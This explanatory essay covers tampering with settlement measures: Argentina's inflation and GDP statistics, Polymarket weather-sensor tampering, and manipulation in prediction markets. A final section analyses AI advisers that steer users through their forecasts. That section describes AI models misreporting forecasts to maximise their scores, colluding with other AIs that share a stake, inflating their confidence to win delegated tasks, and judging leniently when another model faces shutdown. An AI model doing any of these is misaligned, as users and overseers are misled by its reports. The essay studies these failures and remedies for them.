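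Argentina had issued peso bonds whose principal rose with official consumer prices. During the period Cavallo studied, the official supermarket index rose 35%, while an index of online prices rose more than 100%. If the full consumer price index was wrong by as much, the government owed 135 pesos on a bond that began at 100, but would have owed over 200 if the principal had risen with actual inflation. The government would have saved at least 6.5 billion pesos on every 10 billion of such debt.

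Cavallo doubts that Argentina's government understated inflation mainly to pay bondholders less, though that motive looks obvious. Low inflation figures in the budget also let the government avoid sharing extra tax income with the provinces, but he considers both gains negligible compared with the damage. He thinks the government more likely wanted to hide what it took for a temporary rise in inflation, and then found it harder and harder to admit the lie. Bondholders lost money whatever the motive, so people who design a bet can't judge the risk of tampering only by asking who would profit from it.

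Understating inflation also exaggerates growth, because statisticians calculate real growth by removing price rises from the value of output. The government used a higher inflation figure than its consumer price index for that calculation, probably because the index would have implied growth of over 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed. Cavallo used online prices instead and estimated growth of 0.5% in the year to March 2011, when the official figure was about 10%. Understating inflation saved the government money on its inflation-linked bonds, but could cost it money on debts that paid out when growth was high.

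In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for failing to correct its inflation and growth data, the first time it had censured any member. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government overhauled the statistics office.

### Securities that paid when the economy grew

After defaulting on about $94 billion, Argentina persuaded creditors in 2005, and again in 2010, to swap their old debt for new bonds worth far less. Some creditors thought Argentina's growth forecasts were too gloomy. To win them over, it added growth-linked securities that would pay out in any year from 2005 to 2034 in which the economy beat a published benchmark.

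The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) sets out the terms. For holders to be paid for a given year, real GDP had to be above that year's benchmark and to have grown faster than the benchmark since the year before. Holders then shared 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the benchmark, until total payments reached 48% of the securities' face value. If GDP was 30% above the benchmark, a slight fall in growth from just over the threshold to just under it would reduce the payment from 1.5% of the benchmark GDP to nothing.

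Real GDP values each year's output at the prices of a base year, so that inflation doesn't count as growth. The benchmark used 1993 prices. In March 2014 INDEC switched to 2004 prices and updated its methods. That year it reported 2013 growth of 2.93%, below the 3.22% growth in the original benchmark. In December the government announced that it would pay nothing for 2013.

Growth depends on the base year because prices determine how much each industry counts. In 2008, for example, GDP grew by 6.76% in 1993 prices but only 3.10% in 2004 prices. The contract therefore included a formula for converting the benchmark:

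new benchmark = old benchmark × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices).

Argentina argued that it should do this once, using the GDP figures for 2012. That would multiply every year's benchmark by the same number and leave its growth rates unchanged. The investors argued that the formula used each year's own GDP. On their reading, GDP in new prices exceeds the new benchmark only if

GDP in new prices > old benchmark × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices).

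GDP in new prices cancels out, and the test is still whether GDP in 1993 prices exceeds the old benchmark. The growth condition simplifies in the same way, so a change of base year could never create or remove a payment.

| | Argentina's reading | Investors' reading |
|---|---|---|
| When to convert the benchmark | Once per change of base year | Every year |
| Growth in 2013, in 2004 prices | 2.93% | 2.93% |
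| Growth needed | 3.22% | about 1.38% |
| Payment for 2013 | Nothing | about €1.33 billion |

The 1.38% figure came from Guillermo Nielsen, who led the debt restructuring as Argentina's finance secretary. He wrote in 2014, after leaving government, that the securities should pay. His figure implies that the economy grew by about 4.8% in 1993 prices (1.0322 × 1.0293 ÷ 1.0138 ≈ 1.048), well above the original threshold.

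Four funds sued Argentina in London in 2019. They held close to half of the euro securities, according to *Bondholders Awarded €1.33 billion in GDP-Linked Securities Dispute with Argentina* by Brattle, the consultancy that supplied expert evidence for them. In *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023), the High Court accepted the funds' reading of the contract. Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion* (2023) reports that the award of about €1.33 billion covers all holders of the euro securities and carries interest from 15 December 2014 at two percentage points above the main euro lending rate. The Court of Appeal agreed in June 2024 that the contract's words were clear.

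Investors did worse in New York, where a judge ruled in March 2024 that Argentina did not owe six hedge funds the more than $650 million they had claimed for 2013, according to Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell.

The London judgment is final, but the dispute isn't over. Maza (2026), in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, reported in June that Argentina still had to deal with the judgment and faced new claims worth millions. In July the government explained how it would cover its debts until the end of its term, but Lippo (2026), in *La deuda que quedó afuera del programa financiero*, reported that it left out one contentious item, apparently these securities.

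### False figures and convenient methods

Officials falsify a figure when they report something other than what their stated method produces. They can also choose a defensible method because they like its result. Argentina's consumer price index was very probably false, but the change of base year is harder to classify.

The funds accused Argentina of changing the base year to avoid paying, and the timing was suspicious. INDEC had published GDP in 1993 prices for the first three quarters of 2013. It also had the fourth-quarter figures but never published them or a total for the year.

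Argentina also had good reasons to change the base year. The 1993 prices were 20 years old, and international guidance recommends a new base year every five to ten years. Statistics offices normally drop the old series when they switch. The IMF had complained since 2011 that the outdated method overstated GDP, and had pressed Argentina to replace it. A 2016 revision lowered 2013 growth further, to 2.3%, so officials had probably not pushed the original figure down. The High Court never decided whether Argentina had acted in bad faith, because the investors won on the wording of the contract alone.

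The Court of Appeal noted that there is no single true GDP, since every government must choose what to count and how to value it. Moving from 1993 to 2004 prices raised Argentina's measured output by about 27%, even after allowing for inflation. Outsiders can expose a false price index by checking the prices of goods such as milk, but they can't use outside data to prove that a particular base year is right.

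Creditors can guard against a government choosing a method that suits it by fixing the method in advance, as Hanson proposed for futarchy's welfare measure. In 2004 the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments issuing growth-linked debt could keep calculating GDP the old way until the contracts ended, but payments would then depend on an increasingly outdated picture of the economy. Argentina's expert described a hypothetical year in which GDP fell by 10% in 2004 prices but rose by 3.3% in 1993 prices, so the country would have to pay during a recession. This is unlikely, because in records back to 1950 the choice of base year never changed a year's growth by much more than 3.5 percentage points.

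In 2001 Greece lowered its recorded debt with a currency swap that Goldman Sachs arranged and European accounting rules then allowed. It also misreported its deficit, which European Union rules limit to 3% of GDP. In October 2009 a new government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, up from the 3.7% that the previous government had forecast that spring. Statisticians later put it above 15%. Andreas Georgiou, who ran the statistics office that produced the higher figure, faced years of criminal prosecution in Greece, although the European Union's statisticians had accepted his work.

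The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there. In 2021 a law firm investigating for the bank's board found that staff had altered China's data in 2017 under pressure from senior officials. The bank was then asking its members, including China, for more capital. Staff first explored changing the method, such as by combining Hong Kong's results with China's, and then changed some of the inputs, which lifted China from 85th place to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her role. The bank abolished the report.

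### Bettors who went to the source

In 2026, people betting on the daily temperature in Paris seem to have tried to alter records kept by others. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport recorded a sudden jump in temperature and then a quick fall. DL News reported that a handful of new Polymarket accounts won large sums on those two days. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting was more than double the usual volume for such contracts that month.

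Technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data and inspected the station. The service then filed a complaint with airport police about tampering, based on what the technicians found on one instrument. Michigan Public reported that local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause, and that one trader then deleted their account. Internet forum users guessed that somebody had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The police were still investigating in late April.

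A month earlier, bettors had pressured a journalist to change his report of a missile strike. On 10 March, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, a missile that Israel shot down did not count as a strike, according to Particle.news' *Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over $14–$17 Million Polymarket Iran-Strike Bet*, so bettors who stood to lose wanted Fabian to write that Israel had intercepted it. Calcalist's *How a $14 million Polymarket bet turned an Israeli war reporter into a target* describes the pressure they put on him.

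Fabian (2026) recounts the death threats in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*. The messages mentioned his home and family, and one sender claimed a loss of $900,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least one person offered him a share of the profits. Fabian was frightened enough to consider changing the report, but he stood by it and went to the police. The Israeli military later confirmed that the missile had not been intercepted. Polymarket banned the accounts involved and said it would pass their details to the authorities, according to NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike*.

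People who push a price in an election market usually lose money, like the trader who lost $6.9 million betting on Romney. But someone who changes the settlement measure makes money on the trades. Other traders can't undo the change by betting against it, because the measure determines which bets win.

### When traders can change the result

In many markets the people with the best information also have some control over the outcome. An engineer who knows a product will be late may also be able to delay it. Ordinary payments for accuracy can give such people a reason to do harm. On the $1,000 quadratic scale, an engineer who forecasts failure and then secretly causes it earns the full $1,000, more than the engineer could expect to earn by honestly forecasting an uncertain project.

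In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for payments that never reward someone for making the sponsor worse off. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule meets this condition when there is one forecaster and the project can only succeed or fail, because sabotage would lower the forecaster's expected pay.

The solution becomes expensive when there are many forecasters. Suppose a trader in a quadratic market lowers the forecast from 60% to 50%. The trader gains $110 if the project is late and loses $90 if it is on time, a difference of $200. The sponsor could remove the incentive to delay the project by paying the trader a $200 bonus for success. A trader who lowered the forecast from 100% to zero would need a $2,000 bonus. Ten traders who could each do this and sabotage the project might need $20,000 in total, although the market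 alone would cost at most $250 if it opened at 50%. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any payment scheme that never rewards harmful actions costs more than one that sometimes does, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, studied a sponsor running an ordinary market even though its traders can influence the outcome. In their model, Alice and Bob each have a good or bad opinion of an instructor. They bet in turn on the share of good ratings the instructor will get, and then submit the only ratings.

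If Bob is certain to bet, Alice's and Bob's opinions of the instructor hardly matter. The market opens at 50%, and Alice might raise the price to 75% and Bob to 100%. Both then rate the instructor as good. On the $1,000 scale, Alice earns $187.50 and Bob earns $62.50. The sponsor loses the maximum of $250, and the final price perfectly predicts a rating that Alice and Bob made up.

Alice stops at 75% to leave Bob just enough profit to make agreeing with her worthwhile. If he betrays her by giving a bad rating, the result is 50%, and he can profit by moving the price there before voting. From 75%, he earns $62.50 either way. From 90%, he would earn $10 by agreeing and $160 by disagreeing.

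The result changes if Bob is likely to stay out of the market, because the model assumes that he then rates the instructor honestly. Suppose Alice believes there is a 75% chance that his opinion is good. She will set the price at the result she expects only if the chance that he stays out is above about 95.4%. If that chance is 96%, for example, she sets the price at 86%. Below the cutoff she goes back to 75%, which shows only that she thinks Bob's opinion is more likely to be good than bad.

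A rule that keeps most officials from betting on their own decisions may therefore be too weak, at least when only two people control the outcome. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a longer version of the paper, Chakraborty and Das show that prices can carry some private information again when other people, who never bet, also submit ratings. They cite Augur, a betting platform where the people who vote on what happened can also bet on it, as a real system with incentives like those in their model.

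### Which safeguards worked

Independent data exposed Argentina's false inflation figures early but didn't stop them. Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera, was publishing daily price indexes by March 2008, and he dates the deception from 2007 to 2015 in his slides. In February 2011 the government fined several economists and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing their own estimates. Seven provinces later said they would stop publishing their own estimates too. The government could not block software that read supermarket websites from abroad. The government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, much closer to Cavallo's inflation rate than to the official one.

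Holders of inflation-linked bonds could not use the better figures to claim more money, because their contracts paid according to the official ones. A decision market could name an independent index in advance to replace the official one if the two differed greatly. But that would create a reason to threaten or bribe the people who produced the independent index.

The London courts awarded investors in the growth securities a large sum, but the award came more than eight years after Argentina refused to pay. The investors had a contract under English law with a precise formula to enforce, and they did not have to prove what officials intended. People who bet on a national welfare measure might have to sue the government in its own courts.

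Fixing the method prevented Argentina from escaping payment by changing the base year, but it would not have stopped the government from simply falsifying the figures. The English ruling requires Argentina to keep publishing GDP in 1993 prices, and INDEC would still calculate it.

Using several sources helps against both heating a sensor with a hairdryer and threatening a source. Suppose three weather stations read 18.0, 18.5 and 19.0 degrees, and a bet wins if the official temperature is above 21. If the official temperature is the average, someone can win by heating one sensor to 27 degrees. If it is the median, heating one sensor can raise it only to 19. In Paris, the spike stood out when compared with another sensor in the city, but the bets depended on the airport sensor.

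Waiting for a second account would also have made threatening Fabian less useful, since the military later confirmed what he had written. News reports are a weaker check than sensors, because several outlets may repeat the same reporter's story. Officials who confirm a report may have their own reasons to distort the facts.

An exchange can also limit how much people bet on a result that one person or instrument determines. The limit would reduce the reward for tampering in an ordinary betting market, but it would deter tampering much less in a decision market, where a contractor might want a false report in order to win the next contract, even if the bets were worth only a few dollars.

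## AI advisers whose forecasts steer the actions they predict

A forecaster can change an outcome without interfering with it or its measurement directly, by publishing a forecast that people act on. This matters for AI because one proposal for using very capable systems safely is to let them only answer questions. Such a system, called an oracle AI, makes forecasts and leaves the actions to people. But if a user acts on its forecasts, it has the same kind of influence as a trader in a decision market.

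### A score or a stake

An AI adviser is like a trader in a decision market. Its training score corresponds to the trader's payment, and the user who acts on its forecast corresponds to the decision rule. Developers already use strictly proper scoring rules to train language models to forecast, as *AlphaBet* (2026) and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describe. In the latter, training adjusts models towards high-scoring forecasts of news events 7 to 90 days ahead.

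The events in that training had already happened, so no forecast could influence them, and the score never rewarded steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could arise anyway. A model may search through possible answers for the one with the highest expected score. Competition may favour models that score well partly because people act on their forecasts. A model trained only on past events may also keep optimising for high scores after its release, when its answers do have effects.

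An AI can also have a stake in the action it advises on. If a company trains a coding assistant to bring in as much paid work as possible, the assistant gains whenever a user hands over a task, however inaccurate its forecast of success. A designer can remove an incentive that comes from the accuracy score by changing the formula, but a better accuracy score doesn't remove a gain from the action itself. The designer has to eliminate that gain, offset it as Boutilier's rule does, or outweigh it with a share in the result.

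### A bank run that a newspaper can cause

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of what it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that leads customers to rearrange their finances until the model no longer works.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the real chance of a run becomes

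f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the adviser forecasts 30%, for example, the real chance is 24.6%, and if it forecasts 75%, the real chance is 77.2%. A forecast p is called a fixed point if the real chance after it is given, f(p), equals p. There are three fixed points here, at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are honest forecasts, but the bank is much better off with a forecast of 10% than with one of 90%.

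Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of the quadratic score that runs from −1 for a confident mistake to 1 for a perfect forecast. An honest forecast of p has an expected score of p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 at 10%, 0.52 at 60% and 0.82 at 90%. The expected score is therefore lower when the outcome is uncertain, but it is the same for a bank with a 10% chance of a run as for one with a 90% chance.

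The AI gets its highest expected score, 0.892, by dishonestly reporting 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. Among reports that leave a run unlikely, the best is about 3%, with an expected score of 0.844. So an AI that tried only to maximize its score would announce that a run was certain, even though the bank would have had a 90% chance of avoiding one if the newspaper had printed 10%.

### Why a small lie usually pays

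Under the quadratic score, a forecaster's expected score falls with the squared gap between the report and the real chance, and rises as the real chance moves away from 50%. At a fixed point, the report equals the real chance. A very small misreport from there lowers the score only by the square of a very small number, but it shifts the real chance in proportion to its size. If that shift is away from 50%, the gain exceeds the penalty. Some small misreport therefore scores better than the honest report, unless the fixed point is exactly 50% or the forecast has no influence there.

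Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the real chance, and a forecast of 70% makes the real chance 70%. The AI maximizes its expected payoff by reporting 76.7%, which raises the real chance to 71.3%. On the $1,000 scale, its expected payoff is $792.67, compared with $790 for reporting 70%. The incentive to inflate the forecast is therefore weak, but the user gets a forecast that is more than five points too high.

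Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this fault in some cases, even when there is only one fixed point. If the effect of the forecast varies smoothly and at random, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. They also prove that under the quadratic score, the error is at most half the forecast's influence, so if each one-point change in the forecast shifts the outcome's probability by 0.2 points, the error is at most 10 points.

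They calculated the best reports for simple cases without training any AI. For yes-or-no questions, the worst error matched the theoretical limit until influence reached 0.5, where the best report could be 25 points wrong. For questions with five possible answers, they randomly generated 948 usable cases. The average error was equivalent to overstating one answer by seven points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of the cases, the error was at least about 40% larger than this average.

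For yes-or-no questions, a different strictly proper score can make the error as small as the designer likes, but it has to penalise mistakes of the same size very differently depending on the probability. With an exponential score, an influence of 0.5 and a permitted error of one point, a small mistake near 67% is penalised about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. An AI trained this way might learn little about events with even odds. The score would also favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so someone would have to decide beforehand whether a bank run or a calm bank should score higher. For questions with more than two answers, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

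### Removing the reward for influence

A developer can instead train the AI to match what happened after its last forecast, ignoring the effect of the next one. If the newspaper prints 50%, runs follow 47.6% of the time, so the AI learns to report 47.6%. Printing that lowers the real chance to 44.6%, and the forecasts drift down to 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, they drift up to 90%. The final forecast is accurate either way, but the starting point determines whether a run is likely. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, prediction markets with many small traders also end close to a fixed point, because no trader moves the price enough to profit from changing the outcome.

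Earlier work mostly tried to avoid influence. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle sometimes has its answer erased before anyone reads it, and it is scored only on these unread answers. Its best answer is therefore a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Suppose the bank would have a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing. The oracle reports 20%, but once the newspaper prints this, the real chance falls to 15.8%, so the printed forecast is slightly too high.

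This removes the incentive the score creates, but it is a weak defence against a stake, for the same reason that rarely settled bets were in the market for Pork, Inc. If only 1% of answers go unread, an oracle that gains from a bank run can report 100% at an expected cost of $6.40 on the $1,000 scale, instead of $640.

Users can also ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. Suppose an epidemic will happen unless officials order social distancing, and they order it only when the forecast chance of an epidemic is above 50%. A forecast of 80% then leads to no epidemic, and a forecast of 20% leads to one, so no single forecast can be right. But two conditional forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, are both correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

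The user has then recreated a decision market, along with the incentive to steer towards predictable actions that Othman and Sandholm identified. Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating how unpredictable each action is and removing that part from the score. Suppose an AI gives developers of a certain kind a 70% chance of finishing on time, and six of the ten whom the manager hires do so. The penalty is

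(0.6 − 0.7)² − (0.6 × 0.4)/9 ≈ −0.017.

A single penalty can be negative, as here, but on average it equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. Accurate forecasts therefore have an average penalty of zero, whether an action has even odds or is almost certain to fail. The method needs at least two results for every action taken, so it suits routine hiring or lending better than choosing a chief executive. It also gives the AI no incentive to forecast honestly for actions that nobody takes.

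### Two AIs scored against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more AIs for conditional forecasts and score each against the others. If the user takes action a, AI number i receives

score of i's forecast for a − average score of the other AIs' forecasts for a.

The AIs' total scores always add up to zero. If the user takes an unusually predictable action, every AI's ordinary score rises by the same amount, and the increases cancel. When the AIs disagree about an action, the user believes the forecast he or she prefers, then takes the action that looks best.

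Suppose developer A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B has a 10% chance. A single AI under the quadratic score would gain $150 by claiming that A's chance is only 5%, because the manager would then hire B. With two AIs, an honest rival reports 60% for A, the manager believes the rival, and the liar expects to score $302.50 less than the rival. If the liar instead claims 65% for B, the manager hires B, but the liar's forecast for B is 55 points too high, which costs it the same $302.50.

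The proof generalises this example. In any equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing its own report, every AI expects a score of zero. Suppose one AI rated some action above the true value of the best action. The user would then choose an overrated action, and another AI could report that action's true value without changing the choice and expect a positive score, which is impossible in equilibrium. Now suppose an AI underrated the best action. Another AI could report its true value, the user would take it because nothing else looks better, and the honest AI would again expect a positive score. So every AI reports the true value of the best action, and the user takes it.

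Hudson also proves that a scoring method that treats actions, outcomes and AIs alike can achieve this only if it is zero-sum. Such incentives are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. If the user also wants honest forecasts for other actions, they can choose at random among the actions they would be willing to take. Unlike Chen and colleagues' lottery, this never requires giving a disastrous action a chance of being chosen.

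The proof assumes that all the AIs know the same true probabilities. When they don't, an AI can again have an incentive to steer the decision by misreporting. Suppose the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B. The first AI knows both, while the second knows B's but thinks A's is 50%. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and neither gains. If the first AI instead claims 81% for A, the manager hires A, and the first AI expects to gain $27.90 because 81% is closer to the true 70% than the second AI's forecast of 50%.

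Collusion can't raise the AIs' combined score, which is always zero, but it becomes a danger when they share a stake in the decision. In the earlier example, if both AIs gain from the hiring of B, they can both report 5% for A at no cost. Either could win $302.50 by deviating, but two copies of the same model might not, particularly if the shared stake is larger. A single AI with a stake could also get B hired by rating B just above 60%, at an expected cost of about $250. Zero-sum scoring therefore removes the incentive created by the score, but an AI with a large enough stake can still gain by steering the decision.

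### Experiments with small networks

Hudson tested the method in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. One randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and other networks learned to forecast them. A simulated user usually took the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately let training account for a forecast's effect on the user's choice, which ordinary training on past events does not do.

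Networks trained with an ordinary score became better at forecasting the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply because they were steering the user towards actions they could predict. The user's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same network against each other reduced the steering faster than training that ignored the forecast's influence, and gave the user better results. This is also some evidence that the method tolerates small disagreements, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when one AI knows much more than another, or when the AIs have a stake in the chosen action.

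### Does the user have to write down what they want?

Earlier remedies reward an adviser according to how well things turn out for the user. Hudson sees a major advantage in avoiding this, because people find it hard to specify everything they value. If they could, they might as well train an AI to pursue those values directly. With zero-sum scoring, the user only has to look at the forecasts and choose.

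Caspar Oesterheld replied that two AIs with the same information allow a simpler arrangement. One recommends an action and earns more when the user likes the result. The other forecasts the result of that action and earns a normal accuracy score. This also works if the two have different information. The user only has to rate the outcome that occurs, rather than write down a complete set of values in advance.

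Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the full range of possible results. Oesterheld answered that users can do this under either method, and that comparing ranges of outcomes may be harder than judging one. An AI might also learn to favour actions whose forecasts look attractive. He conceded that zero-sum scoring suits some users whom the other methods don't, such as someone who cares about the spread of possible results as well as the average.

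Hudson points out that when a user rates outcomes afterwards, the outcome may have changed what the user wants or the user's ability to report it honestly. An AI rewarded according to that rating could then gain by changing the user, much as a bettor gains by heating the sensor. The choice between the methods depends partly on whether people judge forecasts or finished results more reliably, a question outside the scope of both Hudson's proofs and the toy experiments.

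### What language models do when a report affects a decision

The claim that an AI scored only on accuracy would learn to steer its users rests mainly on theory and on toy experiments like Hudson's. There is more direct evidence about language models that have a stake in the chosen action.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) gave a language model a fee whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it. The user could instead do the task herself at a higher cost, but then she would not see whether the model would have succeeded. The experimenters gave the model its true chance of success, so it could not be mistaken about its own ability. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

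They also tested the model on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside.

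Arghal and colleagues calculate that, given the exaggeration they measured in the first experiment, a user who trusted the model would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest one. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss, because the model gave the same report for many good and bad tasks.

Some exaggeration by AI advisers is easy to undo. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and instructed them to aim for a user estimate that was higher by a fixed amount. Economic theory predicts that such an adviser will give only a vague range, but most of the models reported the true number plus the fixed amount. When that amount was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A user who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true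 number, as traders can discount a manipulator whose aims they know. Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

Payoffs can affect forecasts even when the experimenters give the model no stake. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of events such as a student dropping out, then presented the same evidence with the costs of acting and not acting. When the models answered without written reasoning, their probabilities moved by 16 to 24 points more than random variation would explain. The measure doesn't capture direction, so it doesn't show that the models were steering anyone. Training them to keep their original estimates cut the shift to between 2 and 12 points.

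*Context Over Content* (2026) reports a shift towards leniency in AI judgements of safety, though it did not test forecasts. The judges were told that their verdicts could have consequences for the model they were assessing, such as retraining or shutdown. In 58 of 72 comparisons, they became more lenient or did not change. A model may therefore favour an outcome even when no score or fee rewards it for doing so.

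It is less clear whether a model would discover the subtler incentives in an accuracy score. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) let models choose how honestly to explain their answers under different rules for checking the explanations. When the experimenters listed the expected payoff of each choice, the models almost always took the most profitable one, honest or not. They chose it much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from the rules. An adviser may therefore miss the chance to profit from steering if nobody has told it how, but a more capable model, or one repeatedly rewarded for steering in training, might not.
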